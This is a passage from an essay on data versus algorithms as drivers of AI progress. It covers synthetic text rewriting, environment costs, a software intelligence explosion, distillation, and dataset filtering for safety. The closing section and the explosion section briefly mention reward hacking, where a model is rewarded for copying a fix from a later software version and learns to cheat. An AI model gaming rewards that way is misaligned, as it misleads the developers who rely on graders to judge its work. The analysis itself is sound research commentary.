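| DCLM, the best existing web collection they tested | 13.8 |

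The instructions given to the rewriting model made a large difference, more than its size did. A model with 27 billion parameters produced slightly worse training text than the one with 1 billion, with an average score of 14.8 for the mathematics format. The same pattern held when the model trained on the text had 6.2 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to training very small models. Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to produce a 486-billion-token dataset at up to 30 times less cost than earlier methods.

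Their most important result for the supply of text is that the quality of the pages being rewritten had little effect as long as the original text mixed in with them was good. Pages that developers now throw away could therefore become useful.

However, the experiment doesn't show that rewriting can replace fresh text once it runs out. Each run used 21 billion tokens, though trillions of tokens of original text were available. A direct test would train two large models on the same limited collection, one on many repetitions of the original text and the other on rewritten versions. The 12 tests also included school mathematics and questions about tables, which resemble the two most successful formats. A rewritten page can contain only information from the original page or the rewriting model. Two existing synthetic collections, Cosmopedia and SYNTH, scored 10.3 and 10.0, below the high-quality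 web pages.

### Does hand-made data mean slow progress?

Millidge leaned towards longer timelines partly because he expected hand-made data for every human skill to be slow and very expensive to produce.

The prices of environments give a rough estimate of the cost. The US government's job classification lists 867 detailed occupations. If each occupation needed 5,000 tasks at $2,000 per task, the tasks would cost about $8.7 billion, and training on them would add about $10.4 billion in compute. The total is less than a third of what OpenAI plans to spend on training in 2027. The 5,000 is a guess, and many jobs include work that no program can grade. But unless the guess is far too low, money is probably a smaller obstacle than making good tasks and reliable graders.

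Mathematics is a useful test case because companies trained models on it early and intensively. By 2026, AI systems had moved from competition problems to open research problems, which shows how quickly a skill can improve when answers are easy to check. In January of that year, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might already be shrinking. Another said training on mathematics tasks improves other abilities less than training on some other tasks does. This limited transfer gives some support to Millidge, since a system with a general ability to learn should need less separate training for each skill.

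Greenblatt has argued that progress could be faster because much of the past improvement in pre-training text looks like work that automated researchers could do. They could filter the same web pages in hundreds of ways, train a model on each version and keep the best one. The agent that Kang and colleagues tested on image data already does this on a small scale.

This reply applies better to some kinds of data than others. In his 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt distinguishes writing better filtering code, which resembles algorithmic research, from buying data or paying many people to build environments. Bought data, like machinery, accumulates with spending and can't be reduced to a few ideas. Automated researchers could greatly speed up filtering, but they would still need physicians to supply medical knowledge that nobody has written down, unless the models could learn it from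 patients' outcomes. Filtering also draws on a fixed stock of text, so its gains must eventually run out.

### Research that speeds itself up

The source of progress matters even more for a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster, without more hardware.

According to Epoch AI, the usual model of the pace of progress depends on one number, the returns to research (*r*). Doubling the total research done so far multiplies compute efficiency by 2^*r*. If more efficient software also lets AI systems do more research on the same chips, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

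If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next two take six and three months, so progress accelerates sharply. If *r* is 0.5, the next two take about 17 and 24 months, so progress slows. The dividing line is *r* = 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of it.

Two corrections would change these estimates in opposite directions. Some assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI now guesses ten times. If that guess is right, the same research produced about twice as many doublings in efficiency, which roughly doubles *r*. But part of that efficiency came from using existing inventions in larger training runs, which wouldn't be possible if hardware were fixed. Forethought calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13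 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Using the slower rate would roughly halve *r*.

The corrections almost cancel out, but they come from different kinds of measurement, so the exact result is unreliable. Even the 13-month figure is generous, since it depends almost entirely on the one-off switch from the LSTM. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives around a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a year.

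Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, so automated researchers who start with more compute could find improvements that today's researchers can't. Progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOPs would then be a poor guide to progress at a fixed 10³² FLOPs.

If most algorithmic gains need larger training runs, a legal limit on the size of those runs would stay effective for longer. But a plan to let compute grow while holding back algorithms would probably fail. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would soon notice its advantage.

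Data may offer a way around the compute bottleneck. Epoch AI raises the possibility of AI systems causing explosive progress just by building better environments for their successors. They would have to design tasks and detect reward hacking without much human help, and Barber and Denain's interviewees found those jobs the hardest. The data-centric view therefore predicts steady, expensive progress if people have to make the data, and possibly very fast progress if models can make it.

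At least one company, Anthropic, is pursuing both automated research and more hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing for the company's share sale to mean that its core business plan is "closing the loop" on self-improvement. He also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, so Anthropic evidently doesn't expect better software alone to be enough.

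### A method that needs little data

Byrnes reaches the opposite conclusion about a future method that needs little data. His low estimate of algorithmic gains since the transformer suggests that algorithms will improve slowly as long as developers keep working on the same kind of system. But if someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, its developers would not have to wait for experts to write examples or for companies to build thousands of environments. The pace of language models, which has been set by the slow accumulation of data, would then be a poor guide to how fast the new method could improve.

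People show that such learning is possible. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while DeepSeek-V4 trained on about 330,000 times as many tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and evolution shaped their brains beforehand. It also doesn't show when anyone will find such a method. A forecaster who accepts Byrnes's argument should therefore expect steady progress from current methods but also allow for a sudden change.

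### Who can catch up

Published algorithms also spread more easily than private data. A company that reads a paper about grouped-query attention can use the method at once, but it has no such access to a rival's private collection of medical reasoning. If such collections account for most progress, the leading companies should be able to stay ahead by keeping them secret.

The market for data makes this harder. Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so companies have a strong reason to let suppliers sell to their rivals. Mercor, one such supplier, sells to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer companies. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that any supplier has a lasting advantage over the others, because some AI companies have tried many of them. Several AI companies have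 responded by making more of their own data, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

Chinese companies buy from the same suppliers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk cites a Forbes report from August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies. That is an average of about $83 million each, around a twelfth of Hovde's figure for each leading AI company. The estimate is shaky because it comes from two entrepreneurs who relied on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter also reports that Chinese developers provided only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. Mercor hopes for more business from them and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

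Hovde warns that foreign investment in American data companies could give competitors access to valuable datasets. But a competitor may not need the datasets, because distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, copies some of their effect. If experts have taught a model to reason about unusual diseases, a rival can train on its answers without seeing what the experts wrote. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, although fast software progress in general would also make this less surprising.

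Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Followers will therefore probably stay fairly close behind the leaders, even when the leaders' best data is secret.

### Safety and datasets

Wissner-Gross suggested in 2016 that if datasets matter more than algorithms, people who want AI to be safe should pay more attention to datasets. At the time, few researchers could test this on a capable language model.

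In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the knowledge but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, including up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This supports Wissner-Gross's suggestion, particularly for models that anyone can download and modify. But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in a prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a system that can search for it.

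Filtering also can't remove behaviour that a model learns from its own attempts. If a programming environment rewards a model for copying a fix from a later version of the software, the model gets practice in cheating, however carefully its developers chose the text it was first trained on. Anyone following Wissner-Gross's advice today would have to inspect the graders as well as the documents.
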